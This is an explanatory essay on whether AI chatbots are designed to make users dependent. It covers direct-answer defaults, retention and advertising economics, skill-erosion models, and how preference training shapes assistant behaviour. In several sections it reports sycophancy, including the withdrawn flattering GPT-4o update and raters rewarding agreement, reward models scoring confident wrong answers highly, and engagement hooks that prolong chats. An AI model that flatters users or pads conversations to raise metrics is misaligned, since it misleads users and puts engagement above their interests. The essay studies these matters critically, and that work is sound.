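# Are AI chatbots deliberately designed to make users dependent and do their thinking for them?

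## The accusation and the different things it can mean

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots. People type a question or a task in ordinary language and get back an answer, an essay or computer code. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI of some kind. Companies sell assistants for getting things done, and companion apps such as Replika mainly for friendship, romance or role-play.

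When a user asks for the solution to a homework problem, AI assistants by default give it at once, without first asking a question, offering a hint or inviting the user to try. This behavior is called the direct-answer default. Some companies also offer a guided mode, in which the assistant asks questions and gives hints instead, but the user has to switch it on. Complaints about this default also mention sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, and engagement hooks, which are phrases that prolong a conversation or invite the user to return beyond what the request needs.

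The accusation is that companies build assistants to make users dependent and do their thinking for them, because a user who cannot manage without the product is worth more to the company than one who can. The companies deny it. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it wants people to do what they came to do and then get on with their lives.

Critics differ in how much they allege. A 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times compared AI companies to drug cartels and said that homework help hooks children more easily than drugs do. Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, allege less. They write that developers have tuned assistants to solve tasks eagerly with minimal involvement from the user, that this erodes memory and critical thinking, and that companies have no apparent economic reason to encourage people to use the product less. This charge of bad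 incentives and neglect could be true even if nobody at any company wanted users to become dependent. A heavy ChatGPT user who posted *Is ChatGPT’s conversational style unintentionally encouraging cognitive dependency?* on OpenAI's forum was more cautious still, claiming no evidence of a strategy and arguing that a design can have a bad outcome that nobody intended.

In the denial quoted above, OpenAI adds that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The share of users who come back after a given period is called retention, and a company that sells subscriptions wants it to be high. OpenAI and its critics therefore agree that the company wants people to return, but they disagree about why people do and what harm the company would accept to bring them back.

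### Flattery and finished answers are separate charges

A finished answer tends to end a visit. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula gets it in one exchange and leaves, whereas an assistant that taught the formula through questions might keep the same person typing for ten minutes. Answering directly by default would be a strange choice for a company that cared only about minutes and messages, two typical engagement metrics (measures of how much people use a product). It could still help retain users, since people go back to whatever saves them effort. Flattery and hooks can also lengthen a visit, but a leaked memo about adding hooks to stretch conversations wouldn't explain why the same assistant solves a homework problem outright.

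People easily confuse the two charges, as the forum exchange shows. The user asked whether OpenAI treats dependence on the model for judgement and reasoning as a safety matter, and specified that this meant more than emotional attachment. The company's short reply pointed to its study of affective use, or emotional engagement. Critics can make the same mistake in the other direction. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of chatbots as mental health support, includes an interviewee's complaint that every chat ends with a series of questions, as on social media. The study uses this complaint to argue that companies build these systems to encourage attachment and sustain engagement. The complaint is evidence about hooks, though only one person's impression, and has no bearing on why assistants give complete answers.

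### Who decides what a response looks like

No employee writes the reply that a user sees. Decisions at five layers shape it, and different people at the company usually make them.

The model, the program that generates a chatbot's text, first learns from a huge body of writing. In preference training, the company then shows people pairs of responses and asks which is better, or has a second model predict what people would choose. The choices become a reward signal, a score used to train the model to produce the preferred kinds of responses more often. If the people comparing responses prefer complete solutions to hints, the model learns to give complete solutions, though nobody has written that down as a rule. It learns to compliment users in the same way if people prefer responses that do.

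The training is meant to follow a written guide to the model's behaviour. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. When OpenAI introduced the first edition of the Model Spec, it planned to give the document to the researchers and human trainers who do the preference training. Anthropic has experimented with training a model directly on machine-written stories and documents about who Claude is.

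The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and to avoid unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions. This pushes models towards answering directly by default, and the stated reason is a guess about what users want. OpenAI has since revised the guide, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* arranges it around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the new edition with an earlier one and quotes a passage that faults models both for optimising for immediate approval and for privately deciding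 what someone "really" wants. Critics of flattery can cite the first point, and defenders of direct answers can cite the second, since a person who asked for an answer and got a lesson might fairly call that paternalism.

Neither company promises that its models follow its guide. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* gives a similar warning. The guides are much better evidence of what the companies say they want than of what their products do.

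The system prompt contains instructions that the company places before a conversation and that users normally do not see. Adding a line there can make an assistant chattier or terser without retraining. OpenAI states in its 2025 guide that even outside developers who build on its models may not know these instructions exist or what they contain.

The interface is everything around the text, including buttons, suggested questions, memory of past chats, and the switch for a guided mode. In August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up that appears during long sessions and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Its two buttons are labeled "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A product team can add or remove a pop-up like this without changing the model.

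Companies use tests to decide which version to release. Some tests check behaviour against the guide, and OpenAI has released a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the guide's statements as possible. Others are A/B tests, in which random groups of users get different versions and the company compares what they do. A company that chooses between versions by retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, shapes the assistant's manner even if nobody has written instructions about it.

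An offer of further help at the end of a reply could enter at any of these layers, and for different reasons. In one sample reply that OpenAI marked as correct in the 2025 guide, the chatbot declines to help copy a doctor's signature, lists legitimate ways to speed up an insurance claim, and asks whether the user would like more information on any of them. There the offer reads as ordinary courtesy after a refusal. The same wording would be an engagement hook if a company kept it after every answer because a test showed that it raised the number of messages.

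### Four things people call dependence

In general, a person is dependent on an assistant when they use it habitually and would find it hard, practically or emotionally, to do without it. Writers on the subject use "dependence" for four conditions that can occur separately.

In its mildest sense, the accusation is that people habitually return to chatbots. People also go back to a search engine every day, which doesn't take manipulation to explain. Retention figures measure only habitual return. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on the subject, distinguishes reliance from dependence. People rely on a chatbot when they use it to carry out tasks, and they become dependent when they come to need it for tasks they could previously do alone. The paper makes a parallel distinction for social use.

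Emotional attachment is the social kind of dependence, in which a person values the assistant as company and feels its absence. Some researchers go further and speak of addiction, which requires that someone repeatedly fails to control the behaviour and continues despite serious harm. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that, as of 2026, neither of the two main diagnostic manuals recognised addiction to generative AI.

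Deskilling is the gradual, partial loss of an ability that a person no longer practises. A related problem is that a learner may never acquire the skill in the first place. Deskilling can happen without emotional attachment. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies with an AI aid that spots abnormalities, a kind of tool that doesn't flatter users or prolong conversations. After continued exposure to the aid, the doctors did markedly worse.

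Overreliance means accepting an assistant's output when one should have checked or rejected it. It can happen on the first day of use, before any habit forms. A programmer who uses an assistant daily but tests every line may be dependent on it without overrelying. Chalkidis and Søgaard use the word more broadly, for handing over too many tasks, and call misplaced trust "overconfidence". Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, according to Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* The workers assessed their own thinking, so the survey shows a link between two self-reports but not which causes the other.

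### Why handing over a mental task is often harmless

The worries about skill and overreliance involve cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid instead of doing it oneself. Someone who writes a shopping list, for example, stops trying to remember the items, forgets fewer of them, and loses nothing that matters. A calculator takes over long division in the same way, and Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that it does little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic.

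Much of the argument depends on the qualification about adults. A child who does every fractions exercise with a calculator misses the practice the exercises are meant to provide. Whether offloading does harm depends on whether the person will need the skill later, already had it, and can still tell a wrong result from a right one.

Assistants make these conditions harder to meet because people can hand over so much more. Viktor Kewenig, a cognitive neuroscientist at Microsoft Research, told Undark that people used to offload things like dates to Google, but chatbot users offload critical thinking itself. Steven Shaw of the University of Pennsylvania, speaking to TIME (2026), used the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops directing the work and merely follows. He considers AI use appropriate in some cases, such as structured tasks like coding. The timing of the help also matters.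 *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) cites a finding that people who began a task alone and got assistance afterwards could think more critically about it, provided they had enough time.

### Five readings of "deliberately designed"

The claim that companies deliberately design assistants to make people dependent can mean any of the following, or deny too little to exclude them:

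- Aim: the company wants dependent users and builds the assistant to produce them.
- Accepted cost: the company wants something else, such as growth, foresees that dependence will follow, and goes ahead.
- Selection by a metric: nobody intends dependence, but the company trains or chooses versions by a number that rises when users depend on the product.
- By-product: dependence follows from usefulness, as it does with cars, whatever the company measures.
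- No effect: assistants do not make people dependent in any sense worth worrying about.

Only "aim" is deliberate in the ordinary sense. "Accepted cost" is deliberate in the sense that the company knows about the effect and is responsible for it, much as a factory owner who knows about the factory's smoke is responsible for it. Different readings can fit different behaviours at the same company. For example, flattery might result from a metric, while direct answers might be a by-product.

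If a company aimed to make users dependent, some of its decisions should make little sense otherwise. For example, its planning documents would set targets for dependence, or it would hide a popular guided mode because people who used it came to need the product less. Evidence could also be visible in the product itself, in the form of dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards what serves the company against their own interest. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a type found in companion apps that exploits the human impulse to look after relationships. Helpfulness would hardly explain an assistant that pleaded with people not to close the window, but it easily explains one that solves an equation straight away. Anyone who alleges that an assistant answers directly by default in order to create dependence therefore needs documents or testimony as well as transcripts.

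To show that a company knowingly accepted harm to its users, we would need evidence that it was warned, had a workable remedy and decided not to act. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the technical documentation of seven model families from 2022 to 2025 and found conspicuously little attention to deskilling and addiction. Academic researchers had hardly done better. Among some 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences of 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard counted ten on threats to cognition and mental health, and none on deskilling. This neglect could reflect ignorance as well as indifference. Their explanations include corporate incentives, but also the lack of a legal duty and the difficulty of detecting a slow harm, neither of which requires a bad motive. In August 2025, however, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had in some instances failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency, so the company can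 no longer say that it did not know about users' attachment.

If a chatbot's behaviour arises because the company optimises for a metric, one would expect that nobody asked for the behaviour, that it grows as the company optimises, and that it may embarrass the company. The usual example is the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. If direct answers arise the same way, one would expect a model to give finished answers more often after preference training than before it, and people to rate those answers highly even when they learn less from them.

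If dependence is a by-product, it should appear wherever a tool works well, even where its maker gains nothing from repeat visits. The colonoscopy study fits this prediction. Chalkidis and Søgaard provide weaker support in a demonstration with DeepSeek V3.2, a model that anyone can download and run without paying its developer. DeepSeek answered everyday requests, such as one for a recipe, immediately and at length, and ChatGPT and Gemini did much the same. But the demonstration covered only three requests, and developers train their models by similar methods, so the models would also behave alike if training to improve a metric had produced the behaviour in all of them. When instructed to involve the user, DeepSeek asked questions first. The default is therefore technically easy to change, and a company that learns of a harmful by-product and leaves the default in place is now accepting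 the harm.

If assistants had no effect, users' skills would hold up after long use, and the people who rely on assistants most would prove to have had their problems beforehand. Some evidence on attachment fits this view. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. The evidence on skill fits less well. In trials by Liu and colleagues that The Decoder covered, people who had relied on direct answers did worst once the researchers took the AI away. Participants were grouped by how they had used the assistant, so part of the gap may reflect existing differences between them, but the direct-answer users also fell below their own earlier scores. A drop within one session does not show a lasting loss of skill, and few studies have followed users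 long enough to connect the two.

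## Economic reasoning: when dependence pays and when it costs

A company profits from its users' loss of skill only if that loss changes what the users, their employers or advertisers pay. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, lists the company's sources of revenue: consumer subscriptions, workplace subscriptions plus usage charges, sales to developers who pay by volume, and a free tier with advertising. Friar adds that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", use becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens OpenAI's finances. How much the company earns from habitual use, and whether it also earns more from long conversations, depends on the kind of customer.

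### Subscriptions

Take a subscriber who pays $20 a month, which is what Anthropic charges for Claude Pro on monthly billing. Suppose this person sends 300 messages a month and each costs the company one cent to answer. The company keeps $17. Suppose also that 5% of subscribers cancel in any given month, a rate that businesses call churn. The average subscriber then stays for 20 months (1 divided by 0.05) and brings in $340 over that time. As a formula:

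lifetime value = (subscription + ad revenue per message × messages − cost per message × messages) / monthly churn

Apart from the price, these figures are illustrative, and the formula leaves out what the company spends to develop the model and find customers. The table also includes a free user who sees ads worth two cents a message.

| User | Messages a month | Monthly margin | Monthly churn | Lifetime value |
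| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subscriber | 300 | $17 | 5% | $340 |
| Subscriber, twice the messages | 600 | $14 | 5% | $280 |
| Subscriber, twice the messages, fewer cancellations | 600 | $14 | about 4.1% | $340 |
| Free user with ads | 300 | $3 | 5% | $60 |
| Free user with ads, twice the messages | 600 | $6 | 5% | $120 |

When a subscriber doubles their messages, their lifetime value to the company falls by $60, unless the extra conversation also makes them less likely to cancel. Retention matters more. If churn falls from 5% to 4% while messages stay at 300, the subscriber's value rises by $85, more than the company would save if answering every message were free. Under a flat subscription, the company therefore gains a lot from keeping subscribers but usually nothing from getting them to send more messages.

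Giving direct answers by default suits a company in this position because it keeps visits short and still brings people back. The company may save little, though, because ten short hints may cost no more to produce than one long solution.

How much long sessions reduce a subscriber's value depends heavily on what each message costs the company. At a tenth of a cent, doubling the messages lowers that value only from $394 to $388. At five cents, which is conceivable for requests that need a lot of computation, 300 messages a month leave a margin of $5, while 600 produce a loss of $10. Companies protect themselves by limiting use. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes work by the economist Alex Smolin on why companies sell access through a mix of caps, tiers and credits. Pricing is difficult partly because every customer uses and values the product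 differently.

Long sessions generally don't make money for a company, but they can when free use is capped. The first extra that Anthropic lists for Claude Pro is more usage, so a free user who keeps hitting the limit has a reason to upgrade. In the example, a free user without ads costs $3 a month and a subscriber is worth $340, so the company breaks even on its free users if about one in 113 of them subscribes each month. It may well want free users to use the assistant heavily until they subscribe.

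### Payment by use and contracts with employers

Developers who build products on a company's model usually pay by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. *Cold-Start Pricing of LLM Services under Two-Sided Learning* (2026) notes that at the scale of these services, small differences in price substantially affect what users spend and what providers earn. As long as the price exceeds the cost, the provider gains from longer and more frequent sessions. Friar says this spending grows in proportion to "outcomes delivered", but a rambling answer contains more tokens than a concise one that does the same job. The provider is restrained by the fact that its customer is a business that reads its bills and can try a competitor's model on the same task.

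When an employer buys an AI assistant for its staff, it renews the contract if the work gets done, so the seller benefits when staff use the assistant habitually. Longer conversations bring in money only through the contract's usage charges, and they also take up working time that the employer pays for.

An employer may even accept lower output to prevent deskilling. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that decides which workers to keep engaged in work that AI could do. Involving someone who performs worse than the AI lowers output today, but it builds skill that the firm may need as a fallback and that the worker can take to another job. An employer who thinks this way would want an assistant that leaves some of the thinking to staff.

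A seller doesn't always earn the most by having the AI do as much as it can. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026) models a provider that sells several products to users who differ in how ready they are to delegate. The provider may profit from limiting how much work the AI does, because customers who value full delegation need a reason to choose the more expensive product. Airlines keep economy seats cramped for a similar reason.

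### Advertising in ChatGPT

With advertising, the company gains from longer conversations as well as from people returning. If each message from a free user brings in two cents of ad revenue and costs one cent to answer, the company makes a cent per message, so doubling the messages doubles the margin even if churn stays the same.

However, some messages are worth more to advertisers than others. Friar argues for ads on the grounds that relevant options have value when people are close to a decision. An advertiser would pay to reach someone three messages into comparing washing machines, but might never pay to reach a pupil who spends forty messages on fractions. A company that sells ads therefore has more reason to prolong conversations about shopping than about homework. Still, a conversation without ads can make later ads more valuable. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects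 And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that the ad system interprets what users want over several turns, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that OpenAI also draws on their past chats.

OpenAI was slow, and perhaps reluctant, to adopt advertising. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called ads a "last resort", according to Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*. In December 2025 Altman postponed them in a "code red" directive that put the company's resources into ChatGPT's core functions, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The company announced its plans in January 2026 and began a test on 9 February with some American users of the free tier and of Go, the cheapest paid plan. The ads are labelled and appear below the answers. Free users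 could opt out in exchange for fewer free messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. The lower limit makes economic sense, because OpenAI spends money answering each free message and earns nothing from it without an ad.

The advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $1 billion by the end of August. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the business had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports annualised revenue of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after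 Cyber Monday, but cautions that the higher figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

That is still only about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Spread over the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week, $3 billion a year comes to about 21 cents per person per month. The average for people who see ads must be higher, because the 1.2 billion include subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries without ads. But the free user in the table brings in $6 a month before costs, far more than ChatGPT seems to earn per free user now. One $20 subscriber pays about as much as ads bring in from a hundred average users. At these rates, OpenAI would gain more by persuading a free user to subscribe than by making that user's conversations longer, though this could change if advertising keeps growing.

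Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The arithmetic supports the point about time. The point about return visits also applies to Anthropic's subscriptions, since a subscriber who stops coming back will probably cancel. Anthropic therefore goes too far when it says that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. It also leaves open the possibility of allowing ads later, and promises to be transparent about its reasons if it does.

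Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI helping to shape how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. In a New York Times essay that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarises, she accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads are not wrong in themselves. She objected because people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and a company that used this archive to sell advertising could manipulate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* emphasises that she also doubted OpenAI would keep its own promises about ads.

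When the test began, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the goal was to support broader access while maintaining people's trust. The company also said that ads will not influence answers (Axios, *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). That assurance responds to the fear that a sponsor could buy a recommendation. It doesn't settle Hitzig's worry about personal material or Anthropic's about engagement, because a company can keep sponsors from influencing its answers and still want longer conversations.

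None of this shows that anyone at OpenAI has lengthened a conversation to sell ads. An incentive is only evidence of what would be profitable, and people often pass up profit because of scruples, rules, other priorities or inattention. Hitzig worked on pricing, so her distrust is informed, but it is a prediction about what the company will do under pressure. During the "code red", OpenAI put off ad revenue to improve the product, but even that proves little about motive, since a better product also keeps the people who will later see the ads.

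### Does a seller gain when users lose skill?

Suppose an employee's unaided work is worth $50 an hour, and an assistant can do the whole job to a standard worth $60. The employer would pay up to $10 an hour for the assistant. If the employee gets out of practice and the unaided work falls to $40, the employer would pay up to $20. If the assistant instead adds a fifth to the value of the employee's own work, it is worth $10 an hour at the start and $8 after the decline. Skill loss therefore raises what a seller could charge for an assistant that replaces skill, and lowers what it could charge for one that multiplies skill.

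*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) separates a tool's effect on productivity into a part that is independent of the worker's expertise and a part that scales with it. In the model, a decision-maker chooses how intensively a worker uses AI, trading output now against expertise later. The model does not include the seller's price, but the distinction matters for the accusation that chatbots are designed to make users dependent. A pupil who only wants a completed worksheet needs no skill to benefit from an assistant. An experienced programmer who can spot the assistant's mistakes gets more out of it than a novice, and keeping that ability makes the programmer a better customer.

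To show formally that a company profits by deskilling its users, a model would need both a seller who chooses a design for profit and users whose skill declines with use. The economic models of 2025 and 2026 come close but do not quite combine the two. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), lost skill acts as a switching cost, the economists' term for what a customer gives up by changing products. People face it when they leave AI, not when they adopt it, and it grows the longer they have used AI. This is very nearly what the critics describe, but the model includes only skill erosion, random exploration and crowding as mechanisms, not a seller's strategy. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) likewise finds that skill erosion can lock a population into widespread use. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*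 (2026), people rely on AI because it performs well, practise less, and then have more reason to rely on it. The paper states that this spiral does not come from "an explicit incentive misalignment".

The most fully worked-out account of how people get stuck is by Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*. It rests on these assumptions:

- In each period a worker divides tasks between their own labour and AI, in any proportion.
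- The work loses value with the square of the gap between what the worker did and what the situation called for. Expertise means judging the situation precisely.
- Doing the work oneself improves that judgement quickly, while delegating improves it slowly. Old knowledge goes stale as conditions change.
- Workers look ahead and weigh present output against future skill, over careers that may end in any period.
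- AI learns from a shared record of what workers do. Someone who delegates adds little new to the record, and everybody bears the cost.

Under these conditions, workers who start above a certain skill threshold invest in their own skill and become experts, while those who start below it rely on AI and lose skill until rebuilding it would take longer than a career allows. When every newcomer starts at the bottom, as recent graduates might, the average intensity of AI use in Cai's calibrated economy is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner who took the shared record into account would choose 0.39, and even then some workers would remain dependent.

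The model is consistent with dependence being a by-product, since it doesn't require any company to want this outcome. An AI company might even lose by it, because its systems would be learning from people who increasingly repeat what those systems told them. This assumes that AI needs a steady supply of original human work. Cai accepts that the need is weaker where outcomes can be checked objectively, as in formal mathematics, and applies the argument mainly to judgements such as clinical assessments or legal analyses, which are evaluated late and partly subjectively.

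The workers in Cai's model are also more far-sighted than many real ones. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that users pursue their short-term interest and ignore AI's effect on their skills, and cites evidence that people do use AI this way. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which more accurate advice can eventually leave society worse off, because people stop making the effort that sustains general knowledge. If so, a company could do harm by improving its product, even without flattery or features meant to hook users.

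*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) comes closest to describing low prices followed by exploitation. In its model, a monopolist charges firms for access to AI and for each use, and how much it can charge depends on what displaced workers could earn elsewhere. Those workers may suffer a "double harm": real wages fall when cheap AI arrives, and the workers are hurt again when its price rises. However, the monopolist's power comes from having no competitors, not from having made anyone less able.

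### Competition, switching and memory

Skill loss makes people need an assistant, but not any particular one. A student who can no longer write an essay unaided can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini. A company that deliberately weakened its users' skills would take all the blame if this came out, but would share the extra demand with its rivals. It therefore has a weak incentive to do so, unless it expects to keep most of the market.

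At present, an AI company can't count on profiting from users' dependence. *Up the Stack* describes the leading models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low, and expects competition to push prices towards the cost of producing the text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that a firm that stops improving its model loses value as fast as the best models advance.

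OpenAI faced this pressure in the autumn, when early testers publicly criticised its GPT-6.2 model on its release in November. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that annualised revenue had stayed near $50 billion for two months, about 20% below the company's expectations, partly because of the model's reception. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 received 5.9% of spending by customers who connect to AI models through their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. These customers evidently switch models quickly, but it is less clear that ordinary users do. Revenue can stay flat without users leaving, and in early December OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users.

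Memory could do more to keep users from leaving. An assistant that remembers past conversations saves people from explaining their job, health or writing style again, but a long-standing user who moves to a competitor has to start over. Anthropic's page for Claude Pro lists memory across conversations among the paid features and says customers can cancel at any time, but they lose more by leaving after two years of conversations than after two weeks. Unlike lost skill, stored memories tie the user to one company, so a firm that wanted to lock people in would gain more from memory than from making them worse at writing essays. The memories also help companies that sell ads to target them.

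Businesses face a similar problem. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) says personalisation and vendor-specific assistants add to the cost of leaving a software supplier, but treats the underlying models as easier to swap. Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script* warns that once a company has built its workflows around one model, a rival may have to be dramatically better to win it over. The consultancy adds that this lock-in could break down if AI becomes good enough to convert those workflows from one system to another. A tool that transferred a user's saved memories between chatbots would likewise make switching easier for individuals.

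*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models how competition affects advertising. In the model, a company decides for each question whether to show a free user an answer with or without an ad, and the user then either engages or turns to an alternative such as a competitor. Good experiences with ad-free answers make users more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads drive them away. The company does best by showing an ad only when the immediate revenue exceeds the long-term value of leaving it out. Competition makes ad-free answers the better choice more often. In simulations, heavy advertising raised revenue at first but shrank the user base, and switching to ad-free answers later did not make up the loss.

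The model does not include users' skill. It has a single measure of accumulated experience, which raises retention and leads to subscriptions. That measure would be the same whether users had found the assistant useful, formed a habit or forgotten how to manage without it. A company's own retention figures are ambiguous in the same way.

Competition and reputation work best against faults that users notice. People can leave over an ad or an irritating hook, but they are much less likely to notice that they've become slightly worse at reasoning, or to blame the assistant if they do. If most users are as short-sighted as *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* assumes, a company that offered hints by default would lose users to one that gave finished answers. Competition would then entrench direct answers even if every company preferred that its users keep their skills.

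## Evidence from training methods: how direct answers become the default

An assistant can learn to answer directly without anyone at the company considering whether its users will return. In preference training, people called raters compare responses. If they even moderately prefer finished answers, the trained model may hardly ever ask a guiding question.

### How a moderate preference becomes a habit

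Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard mathematics. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, and that raters choose the higher-scoring response more often, though not always:

probability of choosing A over B = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Suppose a pupil asks for help with an equation. Response A is the solution, and response B is a question about what the pupil would try first. If raters choose A 70% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

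The developer usually fits a second model, the reward model, to many such comparisons, so that it can score responses that no rater has seen. The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the assistant could wander into kinds of text that the reward model scores badly, or collapse into repeating one high-scoring answer. A number called β sets how heavy the penalty is. The best possible result of this training is:

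new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the starting model was equally likely to give A or B, and β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/0.25), which is about 30. Even odds become about 30 to 1, so the model now solves the equation for the pupil about 97% of the time.

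The following table gives the share of direct answers after training, for a model that started at 50%.

| Raters who choose the finished answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 84% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 97% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. With a lighter penalty it exaggerates the split, because giving the favoured response every time earns the highest average reward. The result is the same whether every rater wants a finished answer seven times in ten or three raters in ten always want the question. In the second case, at β = 0.25, the minority would get the question about 3% of the time.

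These numbers are illustrative, and real training may not reach the optimum. The formula also applies to each request separately, so raters who favoured hints for homework and finished answers for recipes could in principle teach a model to do both. The pupil gets a solution only if raters also prefer solutions for homework, or if the reward model applies a preference learned from other requests.

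### What the comparisons reward

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, examined UltraFeedback, a large public dataset used in this kind of training, which compares responses using machine-made preference labels. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If the presence of a question in one response were independent of its presence in the other, the response without a question would have won about 58% of the pairs where only one had a question. At β = 0.25, training on that split would take a model that was equally likely to give either response and make it choose the one without a question about 80% of the time. The true split is probably more lopsided, since a request that invites a question in one response tends to invite one in the other. However, the count covered questions of every kind,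 so training on this data might also discourage closing offers such as "Would you like to know more?"

Shaikh and colleagues also trained a model in two stages and tested it on emotional support conversations. They checked whether the model asked follow-up questions, asked clarifying questions and acknowledged what the person had said at the same points as human supporters did. The first stage, in which the model imitated example conversations, had no consistent effect on this match. During the second stage, preference training, the match got steadily worse for all three behaviors.

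This roughly fits the idea that preference training produces direct answers, but the raw counts fit it less well. Follow-up questions fell from about 20% of replies to 16%, while acknowledgements rose. Clarifying questions made up less than 1% of replies both before and after preference training, against about 3% for the human supporters. The model barely had a habit of clarifying before preference training, so that training can't have removed one. Only about 12% of the example conversations used in the first stage contained any question from the assistant. In the formula, the old probability already favours answering, and the reward then raises the probability of answering further.

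Research on reward models also suggests that training favours direct answers. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a method for identifying what a reward model favours, found "direct task-focused answering" among other traits, meaning a plain answer up front with little commentary or digression. A reward model that favours this trait would give lower scores to a tutor's hint, but also to padding and engagement hooks. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how reward models treat uncertainty. All of them scored confident wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. Asking the user a question also signals that the assistant doesn't yet know enough, so reward models may score it lower too, though the paper did not test that.

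Training on raters' choices can also make a chatbot flattering. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that raters reward sycophantic responses, that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of what people choose, and that longer responses are chosen disproportionately often. Together, these biases would produce long, confident, agreeable and complete answers, even if a company never measured how often people came back.

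A 70% preference for finished answers among raters is weak evidence that pupils, on reflection, want them, though companies could argue that it shows what people want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often respond without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from the way the question is put. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody has shown the same for choices between finished answers and hints, but raters working through a queue of comparisons are a poor stand-in for pupils preparing for an exam, because the raters don't need to learn the material.

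### Judging a reply before the conversation is over

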